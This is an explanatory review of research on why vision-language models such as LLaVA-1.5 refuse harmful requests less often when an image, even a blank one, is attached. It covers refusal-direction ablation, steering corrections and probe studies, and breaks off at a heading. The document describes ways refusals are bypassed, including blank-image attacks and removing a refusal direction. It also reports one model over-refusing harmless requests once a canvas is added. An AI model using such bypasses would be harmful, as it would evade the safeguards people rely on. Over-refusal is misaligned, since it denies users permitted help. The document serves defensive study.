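# The modality gap as an explanation for weaker refusals on image inputs

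## How refusal, image inputs and the modality gap fit together

Many vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, refuse a harmful request typed as plain text but answer the same request when an image accompanies it. Even a blank image can have this effect. A widely discussed explanation is the modality gap, which is the separation between the vectors a VLM produces from images and those it produces from words. The language model inside a VLM learned to refuse from text inputs. On this explanation, adding an image moves the model's internal state away from the region where it learned to refuse, so it doesn't refuse.

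In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that each come with a harmless image. With the images attached, 61.53% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version were unsafe, compared with 1.91% without them. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 31.80% and 0.68%.

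These percentages are unsafe rates. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge says the model answered harmfully. For $N$ requests with answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a judge $J$:

$$\text{Unsafe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{J(y_i) = \text{harmful}\}$$

Papers on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, usually report this proportion as the attack success rate (ASR). The judge is often another language model and differs between papers, which makes their unsafe rates hard to compare. Liu, Shang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, used Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human feedback about harmful content. A low unsafe rate also does not necessarily mean a high refusal rate, since gibberish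 is normally judged safe.

The harm in VLSafe requests is explicit, meaning that the text alone states the harmful request and the model could answer it without using the image. Harm is implicit when it appears only once the model reads the image, for example when a user attaches a photograph of a homemade bomb and asks how to build "this". To test the geometric explanation, a researcher can cleanly compare an explicit request with and without its image, because the request stays the same. Deleting the image from an implicit request also removes the harm, so the researcher has to replace the image with a caption or some other description.

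### How a VLM takes in an image

A typical open VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, a small network, converts those into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language backbone, a language model usually trained on text before images were added, reads the converted vectors together with the prompt and writes the answer.

LLaVA is the standard example, and many of the safety studies use it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the first version from the image encoder of CLIP, an earlier image-text model, and a chat model named Vicuna. Their projector was a single matrix $W$. If $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's output for an image, the backbone receives

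$$H_v = W Z_v$$

In LLaVA-1.5 the projector is a two-layer network, but it serves the same purpose. The vectors in $H_v$, called image tokens, join the input sequence alongside the word embeddings, which represent pieces of text. In LLaVA's training data, the image is randomly placed before or after the user's first question. The backbone then processes image and text tokens with the same layers. Attention lets later positions in the sequence use information from earlier ones, so text that follows an image can use information from it.

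Training runs in two stages. In stage 1 the encoder and the backbone stay frozen, and only the projector changes. The training data are about 595,000 images with captions, and the objective is to make the backbone assign a high probability to the right caption. In stage 2 the encoder still stays frozen while the projector and the backbone both change, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. (Yang and colleagues describe this second stage as training the encoder too, which does not match LLaVA's own paper.)

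Both training stages bear on refusal. Stage 1 accepts any projector output from which the backbone produces the caption, so image tokens need not resemble word embeddings. Stage 2 then changes the backbone's weights using examples about the content of images, not about which requests to refuse. Weaker refusals on image inputs may therefore come from a lack of safety training for those inputs rather than from the modality gap. Text-only refusal evidently survived stage 2 in LLaVA-1.5, which has an unsafe rate of 1.91% on VLSafe without images.

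Newer models keep the three parts but train them differently. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as placing image vectors in the context just like the embeddings of other tokens, but its developers trained all three components together from the second stage on. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers of its successor first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three components in three stages totalling about 2.1 trillion tokens. They followed this with supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The resulting backbone was trained on far more image data than LLaVA's, so results from LLaVA may not carry over to it.

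Qwen3-VL also feeds image information into its backbone at more than one point. It takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the internal vectors at the backbone's first three layers, a technique known as DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in the Granite models, which also add visual features at several layers. In such models, a measurement taken only at the backbone's input misses the visual features added at later points.

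### Hidden states and the refusal direction

At every layer, the backbone holds one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer uses attention and a small feed-forward network to compute an update from the hidden states, then adds the update to them. Because a token can draw only on tokens before it, only the last input token has access to the whole prompt, including any image. The model also generates the first word of its answer from this position. Most studies of image inputs and refusal therefore examine the last input token's hidden state.

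Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple pattern in these states. They worked with text-only chat models, 13 of them, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded hidden states at the tokens of the chat template that follow the instruction. They then averaged the states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

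$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x^{(l)}(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ for instruction $t$. This difference-in-means method gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues chose as the refusal direction the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

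They tested it by changing hidden states while the model ran, a practice now known as steering, which leaves the weights as they are. Adding the vector, $x' = x + r$, moves a harmless request towards the average harmful one. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, then declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The opposite test removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, this is

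$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

and it made the models comply with requests that they had refused. Building the same removal permanently into the weights raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B the rise was from 0% to 22.6% with the default system prompt in place, and the modified model reached 79.9% without it.

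Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction, which affects how to read the image studies. A vector built from harmful and harmless inputs might capture that the request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or some of both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two by taking a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction. Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction could make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects in a prompting task designed to tell them apart. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (0 would be exactly perpendicular). Some VLM studies build their directions from harmful and harmless inputs and others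 from refused and answered ones, so "refusal direction" may refer to different vectors in different papers.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign requests. So a steering method can lower the unsafe rate on image inputs simply by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. A study cannot rule this out if it reports results only for harmful requests.

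### What the modality gap is, and where it comes from

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the term for models like CLIP, which is not a VLM in the sense used above and writes no text. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for captions, and its training is contrastive: the loss falls when an image and its own caption are similar and rises when an image resembles someone else's caption. One would expect the two sets of vectors to mix. Instead they occupy two separate regions. Liang and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the centres of the two sets,

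$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors for the $i$-th image and its caption, all scaled to length 1. On 5,000 pairs the gap had a length of 0.82.

Liang and colleagues argue that the gap starts with the encoders' random starting weights and that contrastive training preserves it. Deep networks tend to map all their inputs into a narrow cone, even before training, and the cone's position depends on the starting weights, so two encoders with different weights begin with different cones. When the researchers shifted the vectors of a trained CLIP to close the gap, the loss went up, though this effect faded as they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near misses from good matches. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04). It ended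 with a gap of 0.75, against 1.30 for a model with the usual start, so both the starting point and the training contribute.

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, reject both parts. They measure the gap as the angle between the two centres and prove that, with enough data, the contrastive loss reaches its minimum when the gap is zero, even if each modality stays inside a cone. A gap remains at the minimum only if the image vectors and the text vectors have collapsed into different subspaces, each with fewer dimensions than the full space. In their model of this case, the gap cannot shrink below the smallest angle between the two subspaces. They call this dimension collapse the true origin of the gap.

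The question is not settled. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with identical starting weights on two altered views of the same handwritten digits. Although there was no gap at the start and no difference in modality, a gap opened at low temperatures, which they attribute to the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after the causes that Liang and colleagues name had been removed. Part of the conflict may arise because the theorems of Yi and colleagues describe where the loss is lowest, while the experiments show where training ends up.

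Little of this applies directly to LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. Its text vectors are Vicuna's word embeddings, which were not trained contrastively. A separation between image tokens and text tokens inside LLaVA therefore needs its own explanation, and the obvious place to look is the training of the projector.

Liang and colleagues found that widening CLIP's modality gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced how often CLIP gave offensive labels to photographs of faces, and they did not regard the gap as a defect. Yi and colleagues argue that moving all image vectors by the average offset distorts their distribution, which would explain why CLIP's performance sometimes gets worse after such a shift. Several corrections for VLMs also subtract a single average vector, though from hidden states rather than from CLIP's outputs.

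### Two quantities under one name

Papers on VLM safety use "modality gap" or "representation gap" for two different measurements.

The first is the distance between image tokens and text tokens. Yang and colleagues measured it at the input of a LLaVA-1.5 model and found that image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from one another. They also use the Modality Integration Rate, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets of tokens at every layer and adds up the differences.

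The other is the image-induced shift, which concerns the last input token. If $h^{(l)}(x, \text{img})$ is its hidden state at layer $l$ for request $x$ with an image, and $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the state for the matched text-only input, the shift is

$$s^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(x, \text{img}) - h^{(l)}(x)$$

The last token is text or a chat-template marker in both conditions, so its hidden state differs only because of what it has taken in from the image through attention. Image tokens could lie very far from text and shift this state very little if the model gives them little attention, or lie close to text and shift it a lot, as an extra paragraph of text would. Any working VLM must show some shift, because an unchanged state could carry no information about the image. The existence of a shift is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its direction matters more, and so does whether it remains when the image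 has no content.

### The hypothesis as four claims

Liu, Shang and colleagues reason that image and text inputs end up in distinct regions of the model's representation space because developers train the vision and language parts separately. They argue that the hidden states for image inputs therefore differ from the distribution the backbone was trained to handle, and that its ability to refuse does not carry over to them. This argument makes four claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

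1. Image tokens lie outside the distribution of text tokens. It would count against this if image tokens were no further from text tokens than text tokens are from each other, at every layer where the image enters.

2. Image tokens shift the hidden state from which the model generates its answer. It would count against this if the last-token state with an image differed from the text-only state by no more than it does between two wordings of the same request.

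3. That shift, and not the meaning of the image, weakens refusal. It would count against this if images without content left refusal intact while meaningful ones weakened it, or if a caption with the same content weakened refusal as much as the image did. So would a shift that looked the same for requests the model refused and for requests it answered.

4. Undoing the shift restores refusal. It would count against this if removing the shift left the unsafe rate where it was, or if a random vector of the same length worked equally well.

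The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe give claim 3 some initial support. The unsafe rate was 1.91% for the request alone, 61.53% with the image, and 5.52% when Liu, Shang and colleagues replaced the image with a caption. However, a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, so the comparison does not fully separate an image's meaning from its format. Implicit harm is more difficult for the hypothesis, because the shift then carries the information that makes the request harmful. A correction that removed the whole shift would leave the model with an innocent-looking question and no reason to refuse.

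Claim 4 is the easiest to test and the easiest to overinterpret. Adding a refusal direction made a text-only model refuse a question about yoga, even though there was no image and so no shift to correct. A correction that lowers the unsafe rate on image inputs might likewise work by pushing every state towards refusal, regardless of what had weakened refusal. To support claim 3 as well, the correction should restore refusals of harmful requests to roughly the text-only rate, leave answers to harmless image questions unchanged, and do better than a general push towards refusal of the same strength.

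## Blank images and subtracting the shift they cause

If the presence of an image is enough to weaken refusal, a blank image should weaken it too. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the unsafe rates of LLaVA-1.5 on VLSafe with each harmful request in five versions. Three versions include an image: the original picture, a blank one, or the original with random noise added to destroy its meaning. The other two are text only, with a caption in place of the picture or with the request alone.

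They also used a second dataset, which they built from JailbreakLLMs, a collection of jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. They paired 330 of these prompts with photographs from COCO, a large set of everyday images. Besides the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, they tested ShareGPT4V, which has the same design. All three models date from 2023. The unsafe rates, in per cent, were:

| Input | LLaVA 7B, VLSafe | LLaVA 13B, VLSafe | ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | LLaVA 7B, jailbreaks | LLaVA 13B, jailbreaks | ShareGPT4V, jailbreaks |
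|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 | 21.52 | 12.42 | 19.32 |
| Blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 | 23.94 | 16.29 | 23.86 |
| Noisy image | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 | 25.76 | 14.77 | 24.24 |
| Caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 | 4.85 | 1.82 | 8.33 |
| Request alone | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 | 12.73 | 3.03 | 10.23 |

### Why the blank image matters

An ordinary picture adds both information and image tokens to the model's input. These effects can be separated by comparing a caption, which supplies most of the information without the image tokens, with a blank image, which supplies only the tokens. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, the caption raised the unsafe rate by less than 4 percentage points over the request alone, while the blank image raised it by 55. Replacing the blank image with the real one added fewer than 5 points. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the blank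 image raised the unsafe rate more than the real one did.

The noisy images support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because noise added to a photograph may leave some of its content visible.

VLSafe makes this result more likely because its pictures are harmless and add little to a harmful request. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a test with generated harmful images at four levels of noise, the highest of which left only noise. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when more of the harmful picture was visible. Image content can therefore weaken refusal beyond any effect of the image's presence.

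The effect also depends on the wording of the request. On the jailbreak prompts, a blank image raised the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by only 11 points, from 12.73% to 23.94%. Adding a caption to the same prompts lowered the rate to 4.85%. People write jailbreak prompts to get past refusals in plain text, and an unrelated sentence about a photograph might interfere with that wording.

An image can weaken refusal in these models even when it is blank, but this does not establish that the modality gap is the cause. A blank image adds vectors that may lie far from any text, as the hypothesis requires, but it also makes the input longer and marks the request as being about an image. If LLaVA answers such requests because its training on images did not cover refusal, the unsafe rates would be the same as if the modality gap were the cause.

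### Blank images in newer models

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on four commercial models and seven open ones. The only change was adding the same blank canvas to every request, and the direction of the effect varied by model. Attack success rose by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which agrees with the older result, and from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B. It fell from 18% to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 14% to 13%.

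Some of the models that became safer also became less useful. With the canvas attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 12%. The canvas's color and size also affected refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on these requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large canvas than with a small one.

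Zhang and colleagues also checked whether input length could explain the increase in refusals on Qwen3-VL-8B. They padded the text with neutral filler until it used about as many tokens as the largest canvas. The model refused 54% of the harmless requests with or without the filler, and 86% with the canvas. This rules out length as the explanation for that model. Liu and colleagues did not run this control on LLaVA.

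Other recent models show little effect. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models. Most of them rarely answered a harmful request on its own, and adding a harmless, unrelated image made little difference. With GPT-4o, the requests succeeded 1.3% of the time without the image and 0.0% with it.

These results suggest that an unfamiliar kind of input does not automatically weaken refusals. The same blank image can make one model more likely to answer and another more likely to refuse, so how developers train a model on images probably matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' answers but not their hidden states, so their experiment cannot show whether the image shifts those states in different directions or whether similar shifts have different effects.

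### What the plots of hidden states show

To connect the unsafe rates to the models' internal states, Liu and colleagues took the hidden state of the last input token at the top layer for all five versions of each request. They plotted these states along the first two components from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Text-only inputs formed one region and inputs with images formed another, even when the images were blank or noisy. The pattern held for all three models and was clearest on VLSafe.

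This supports the claim that an image, even a blank one, shifts the state from which the model generates its answer. It is much weaker evidence that the shift affects refusal. Three of the five groups of inputs contain an image and two do not, so PCA will pick out any large difference between them, whether or not it affects refusal. The plots mark the type of input but not whether the model refused the request.

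Using the top layer causes another difficulty, because the state there determines the first word of the answer. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly every text-only request and answered most of those with images, so its top-layer states would have to differ even if image tokens looked exactly like text tokens in lower layers. The separation could partly result from the different answers. The clusters also separate less clearly on the jailbreak prompts, where the unsafe rates are closer, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

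Liu and colleagues interpret the text-only region as the distribution the language backbone was optimised for. Strictly, though, it shows how the finished VLM handles text, after training on images changed the backbone.

### Deriving the correction

Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), tries to undo the shift while the model runs. It starts from a model of what an image does to the hidden state:

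$$h(x, \text{img}) = h^*(x, \text{img}) + \alpha\,[\,h(x, \text{img}') - h(x)\,]$$

On the left is the actual state for request $x$ with its image. The term $h^*$ is an ideal state, which contains the information from the image but none of the disturbance. The bracket is the shift caused by a meaningless image $\text{img}'$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that shift is present. Solving for the ideal state gives the correction:

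$$h^*(x, \text{img}) = h(x, \text{img}) + \alpha\,[\,h(x) - h(x, \text{img}')\,]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the terms can be regrouped:

$$h^*(x, \text{img}) = h(x) + [\,h(x, \text{img}) - h(x, \text{img}')\,]$$

The corrected state is then the text-only state plus whatever the real image adds beyond a meaningless one. In principle, this would avoid losing the information in the image, which happens when the whole image-induced shift is removed. But it works only if a meaningless image causes the same disturbance as a real one, and the information in the real image simply adds to that disturbance. Liu and colleagues call the formula an interpolation and assume this additivity without testing it separately.

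CMRM comes in two forms. The sample-level form computes the difference afresh for every request $i$ and every layer $l$:

$$v^{l(i)} = h^{l(i)}(x) - h^{l(i)}(x, \text{img}')$$

Estimating the shift means running the request two more times, once without an image and once with a meaningless one. The dataset-level version collects the differences between these two runs over a separate set of examples, called the anchor set. It uses their first principal component as one fixed vector per layer for all requests.

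### A sign error, and what the first component measures

The published equations contradict each other. Equation 3 adds the text-only state minus the meaningless-image state, as the derivation requires. Equation 5 defines $v$ as this same difference, but equation 6 subtracts it:

$$h_{\text{aligned}} = h(x, \text{img}) - v$$

Taken literally, that would push the state further from the text-only one. If the input's image were the meaningless one, it would double the shift. The contradiction appears in the 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues and remains in the version published at ACL in 2025. It is most likely an error in the write-up rather than the experiments, because a plot shows the corrected states moving towards the text-only cluster. A reimplementation of the sample-level form would need to add the vector.

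For the dataset-level form, fixing the sign in the equation is not enough. A principal component is a line through the data, and both directions along it are equally valid, so the researcher has to choose one. The component's length is also conventionally set to 1, whatever the size of the shift.

A larger question is whether the first component represents the average shift at all. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the text-only and meaningless-image states for example $i$, and $\bar{d}$ for the mean of these differences. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first and then finds

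$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\big)^2$$

The first principal component is the direction in which the shifts differ most from one another. If a blank image moved every request by exactly the same vector, the mean would equal that vector, and PCA would find nothing because no variation would remain after subtracting the mean. If researchers skip that subtraction, the first component tends to follow the mean shift when that shift is large. Liu and colleagues describe their component as the direction of most variance, which matches the standard procedure. In their plot, however, the corrected states lie close to the text-only cluster, which suggests that the vector they used was similar to the mean shift.

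The distinction affects how to interpret CMRM's success. The main anchor set combined a fifth of VLSafe and a fifth of the jailbreak set, both harmful, with ordinary image questions from LLaVA-Bench-Coco. With a blank image, the model often answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, but it wasn't refusing the ordinary questions to begin with. The shifts may therefore vary most along the direction from answering to refusing, which would make the fixed vector close to a refusal direction.

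### What the correction achieved

CMRM lowered the unsafe rate sharply in every model. The last two columns give usefulness scores. On LLaVA-Bench-Coco, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with reference answers. ScienceQA measures accuracy on science questions.

| Model and correction | VLSafe, unsafe (%) | Jailbreaks, unsafe (%) | LLaVA-Bench-Coco | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, none | 61.53 | 21.52 | 79.20 | 68.03 |
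| Dataset-level | 5.41 | 8.33 | 78.70 | 65.89 |
| Sample-level | 3.15 | 4.55 | 77.30 | 66.14 |
| LLaVA 13B, none | 31.80 | 12.42 | 89.70 | 73.10 |
| Dataset-level | 4.95 | 4.92 | 90.50 | 73.20 |
| Sample-level | 0.79 | 3.03 | 89.60 | 72.65 |
| ShareGPT4V, none | 57.09 | 19.32 | 92.30 | 66.73 |
| Dataset-level | 1.91 | 3.79 | 90.10 | 65.24 |
| Sample-level | 1.46 | 1.14 | 91.40 | 66.13 |

The usefulness scores fell by at most about 2 points. The sample-level form slowed answers modestly, with LLaVA-1.5-7B averaging 1.42 seconds per answer on VLSafe, compared with 1.13 without it. For comparison, fine-tuning the same model on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, brought its unsafe rate on VLSafe to 2.03% or 0.23%, depending on the training mix.

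These numbers show that changing the last token's hidden states can restore refusal while the image tokens remain in the input. They are less informative about why refusal had weakened. For a request that the model refuses in plain text, the sample-level vector points from a state that often leads to an answer towards one that leads to a refusal, so adding it should restore the refusal however the image removed it.

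Several of the corrected rates are also lower than the text-only rates, so something beyond CMRM undoing the shift was making the answers safer. ShareGPT4V gave unsafe answers to 10.23% of the jailbreak prompts in plain text, but to only 1.14% with an image and the sample-level correction. Blank images give the clearest comparison, because the formula should return them to roughly the text-only state. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.73% of the jailbreak prompts alone, and to 4.17% with a blank image and the sample-level correction.

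One possible explanation is that the edits accumulate. CMRM changes the last token's state at every layer, and each layer passes its result to the next. If the correction vectors come from runs without edits, then at later layers CMRM adds the full correction to a state that earlier edits have already moved towards the text-only one. The total correction can then exceed the shift it was meant to cancel.

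This also complicates the layer test, in which Liu and colleagues applied the dataset-level edits to only some layers. Changing all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an unsafe rate of 4.32% on VLSafe, and changing only layers 5 to 24 gave 16.94%. They conclude that editing every layer is essential. But editing fewer layers also makes the total correction smaller, so the test does not show that the outer layers have a special role. In ShareGPT4V the restriction made little difference, with 1.91% for all layers and 3.49% for layers 5 to 24.

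The transfer test is more encouraging. With a vector taken from VLSafe alone, the dataset-level form reduced the unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts from 21.52% to 6.06% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 12.42% to 5.45% for the larger version, and from 19.32% to 6.82% for ShareGPT4V. The vector had therefore captured something common to two quite different styles of harmful request. The test also removes the worry that the usefulness scores depended on the main anchor set sharing its source with one of the two usefulness tests, since LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 82.90 on LLaVA-Bench-Coco when the vector came only from VLSafe. The low unsafe rates on VLSafe in this test are weaker evidence, because the vector came from the same requests.

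### When the correction goes too far

For the dataset-level form, Liu and colleagues found that a strength of 1.0 worked well. Higher values sometimes lowered the unsafe rate further but made the model less useful. At 2.0, the hidden states overshot the text-only cluster, and the model stopped producing sensible answers. When asked how to use skis to harm people on a slope, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied only that it was not sure about something.

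The sample-level form showed a similar problem at a strength of only 1.0, where the model answered the same question with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." At 0.7, the model said that using skis to hurt people was inappropriate and gave safety advice. Only the answer at 0.7 shows that the model recognised the request as harmful, but Liu and colleagues count any safe answer as a refusal, so their unsafe rates do not distinguish restored refusals from confused replies.

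They also did not test whether CMRM makes a model refuse harmless requests. It does not make the model refuse everything, because such a model would have scored badly on LLaVA-Bench-Coco and ScienceQA. But neither benchmark is designed around harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store household poisons safely, which a general push towards refusal would affect first. The experiments do not compare CMRM with a random vector or an ordinary refusal direction of the same strength, so they cannot show whether it works by undoing the shift or by pushing the model towards refusal in general.

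## Whether images make harmful requests look safe to the model

CMRM subtracts the whole shift that a blank image causes, and Liu and colleagues did not work out which part of it affects refusal. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked at the direction of the shift. They argue that an image moves the model's internal state for a harmful request towards the region where harmless text requests lie, so the model treats the request as safer than it is and answers. They call this safety perception distortion.

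### Comparing an image with its caption

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which the harm is implicit. The requests came from eight categories of clear harm, such as fraud, malware and physical harm. Each request has three versions of its image: a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion, a typographic image that spells out the harmful words, and a combination of the two. For harmless requests, they took 160 examples from LLaVA's own training data and made typographic and combined versions of those too.

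They then made a text-only version of every input by keeping the prompt and replacing the image with a caption. The VLM under study wrote the caption itself, with the request in view. If $c$ is the caption, the shift at layer $l$ is

$$m^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(x, \text{img}) - h^{(l)}(x, c)$$

Removing the image from these requests would also have removed the harmful content. Replacing it with a caption keeps most of the meaning, so the two versions differ mainly in format.

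The caption still doesn't match the image exactly. It leaves out visual detail, and it may state the harm more plainly than the picture does, since the model wrote it to suit the request. Some of the distance between the two states could then come from the caption making the text version look more harmful, rather than from the image making the request look safer.

### What the probes found

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from a model's hidden states. If a simple probe succeeds, the states contain that information in an easily readable form. Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell harmful from harmless inputs, using the last token's state. They trained on 128 requests of each kind and tested on the other 32. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, another open VLM, the accuracies in the middle layers were roughly these:

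| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text with captions | Text with captions | 90% |
| Inputs with images | Inputs with images | 65% |
| Text with captions | Inputs with images | 60% |

On image inputs, the text-trained probe's errors were mostly harmful inputs labelled as safe. It labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Random guessing would label 50% of each group correctly.

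Comparing the second and third rows shows whether the images did more than add the same vector to every state. If that were their only effect, a text-trained probe would fail because its dividing line would be in the wrong place. A probe trained on image inputs would learn a new line and do as well as a text-trained probe does on text. It reached only 65%, so the images also made harmful and harmless inputs harder to separate.

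The harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets, so the probe may have reached 90% on text partly by recognising each dataset's style. That does not easily explain the drop, because the same prompts accompany the images.

Zou and colleagues also plotted the states at layer 15 with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless text inputs formed separate groups, while the image inputs overlapped and mostly fell on the harmless side of the line between the text groups. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together and does not preserve directions, so the probes are better evidence of which way the states moved.

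### Which way the shift points

To measure the direction, Zou and colleagues averaged the states of the harmless text inputs and subtracted the average for the harmful ones:

$$s^{(l)} = \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{text, harmless}} - \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{text, harmful}}$$

This safety direction runs from harmful to harmless, the opposite way to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. They then compared it with the average image-induced shift $\bar{m}^{(l)}$ for a group of harmful requests:

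$$\cos(\bar{m}^{(l)}, s^{(l)}) = \frac{\bar{m}^{(l)} \cdot s^{(l)}}{\|\bar{m}^{(l)}\|\,\|s^{(l)}\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the image moves harmful requests straight towards the harmless side, and 0 would mean that the movement is unrelated to that direction. The similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model failed to refuse and below 0.2 for those it refused. It was also positive for harmful requests with a blank image.

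This is better evidence for the modality-gap explanation than the plots by Liu and colleagues, because here the shift differs between requests the model refused and requests it answered.

However, the correlation with attack success is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zou and colleagues formed two of their four groups by sorting requests by outcome, so those groups have success rates of 100% and 0% by definition. Like other directions built from harmful and harmless inputs, $s$ may also partly point from refusing to answering. A request that the model is about to answer would then lie further along $s$ even if the model had detected the harm. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* argues that models do detect the harm in such cases.

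### When the model cannot read the harm in the picture

The same paper also criticises the use of implicit harm, because a picture can easily show a bomb or a violent act, but fraud, privacy violations and economic harm are difficult to infer from an image. All three are among the eight categories that Zou and colleagues used. If the model doesn't work out that a picture of a man at a laptop stands for fraud, the request as it understands it is harmless. A probe would then find no sign of harm, even though nothing had distorted the model's perception of safety.

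The paper's other objection is that implicit-harm benchmarks rewrite the text, so a jailbreak might succeed because of the new wording rather than the image. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between an explicit text question and a reworded question with an image. It applies less to the paired data, because the image and caption versions contain the same prompt.

The problem of reading the picture affects the cosine similarities as well as the probes. Write $\bar{m}_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar{m}_{\text{harmless}}$ for the average shifts of the two kinds of request. If the model cannot tell them apart once the harm is in an image, their average states with images will be about the same. It follows from the definitions that

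$$\bar{m}_{\text{harmful}} \approx \bar{m}_{\text{harmless}} + s$$

So the shift of the harmful requests contains the safety direction whether the model misreads the image or the image distorts its judgement. The shift of harmless requests would help to separate these explanations, because it shows what images do when there is no harm to miss, but Zou and colleagues report cosine similarities only for harmful requests.

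There is some evidence that the models could read the pictures. They wrote the captions themselves, and a probe on the captioned text reached about 90%, which suggests that the captions usually conveyed the harm. But captioning is a separate task that lets the model use many tokens to process the image. When it answers the request directly, it may not have extracted the same information by the last input token.

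The published accuracies combine all three types of image, and a breakdown by type would also help. Typographic images contain the harmful words, so a probe should be much more accurate on them if the difficulty lies in interpreting pictures.

The blank-image comparison largely avoids this problem. Zou and colleagues describe adding a blank image to the harmful requests from the text-only set, in which the caption describes the harmful content in words. The image contains nothing for the model to read, yet the average state still moves towards the harmless side. This is evidence that the presence of an image has an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to explain the failures on real images.

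### ShiftDC step by step

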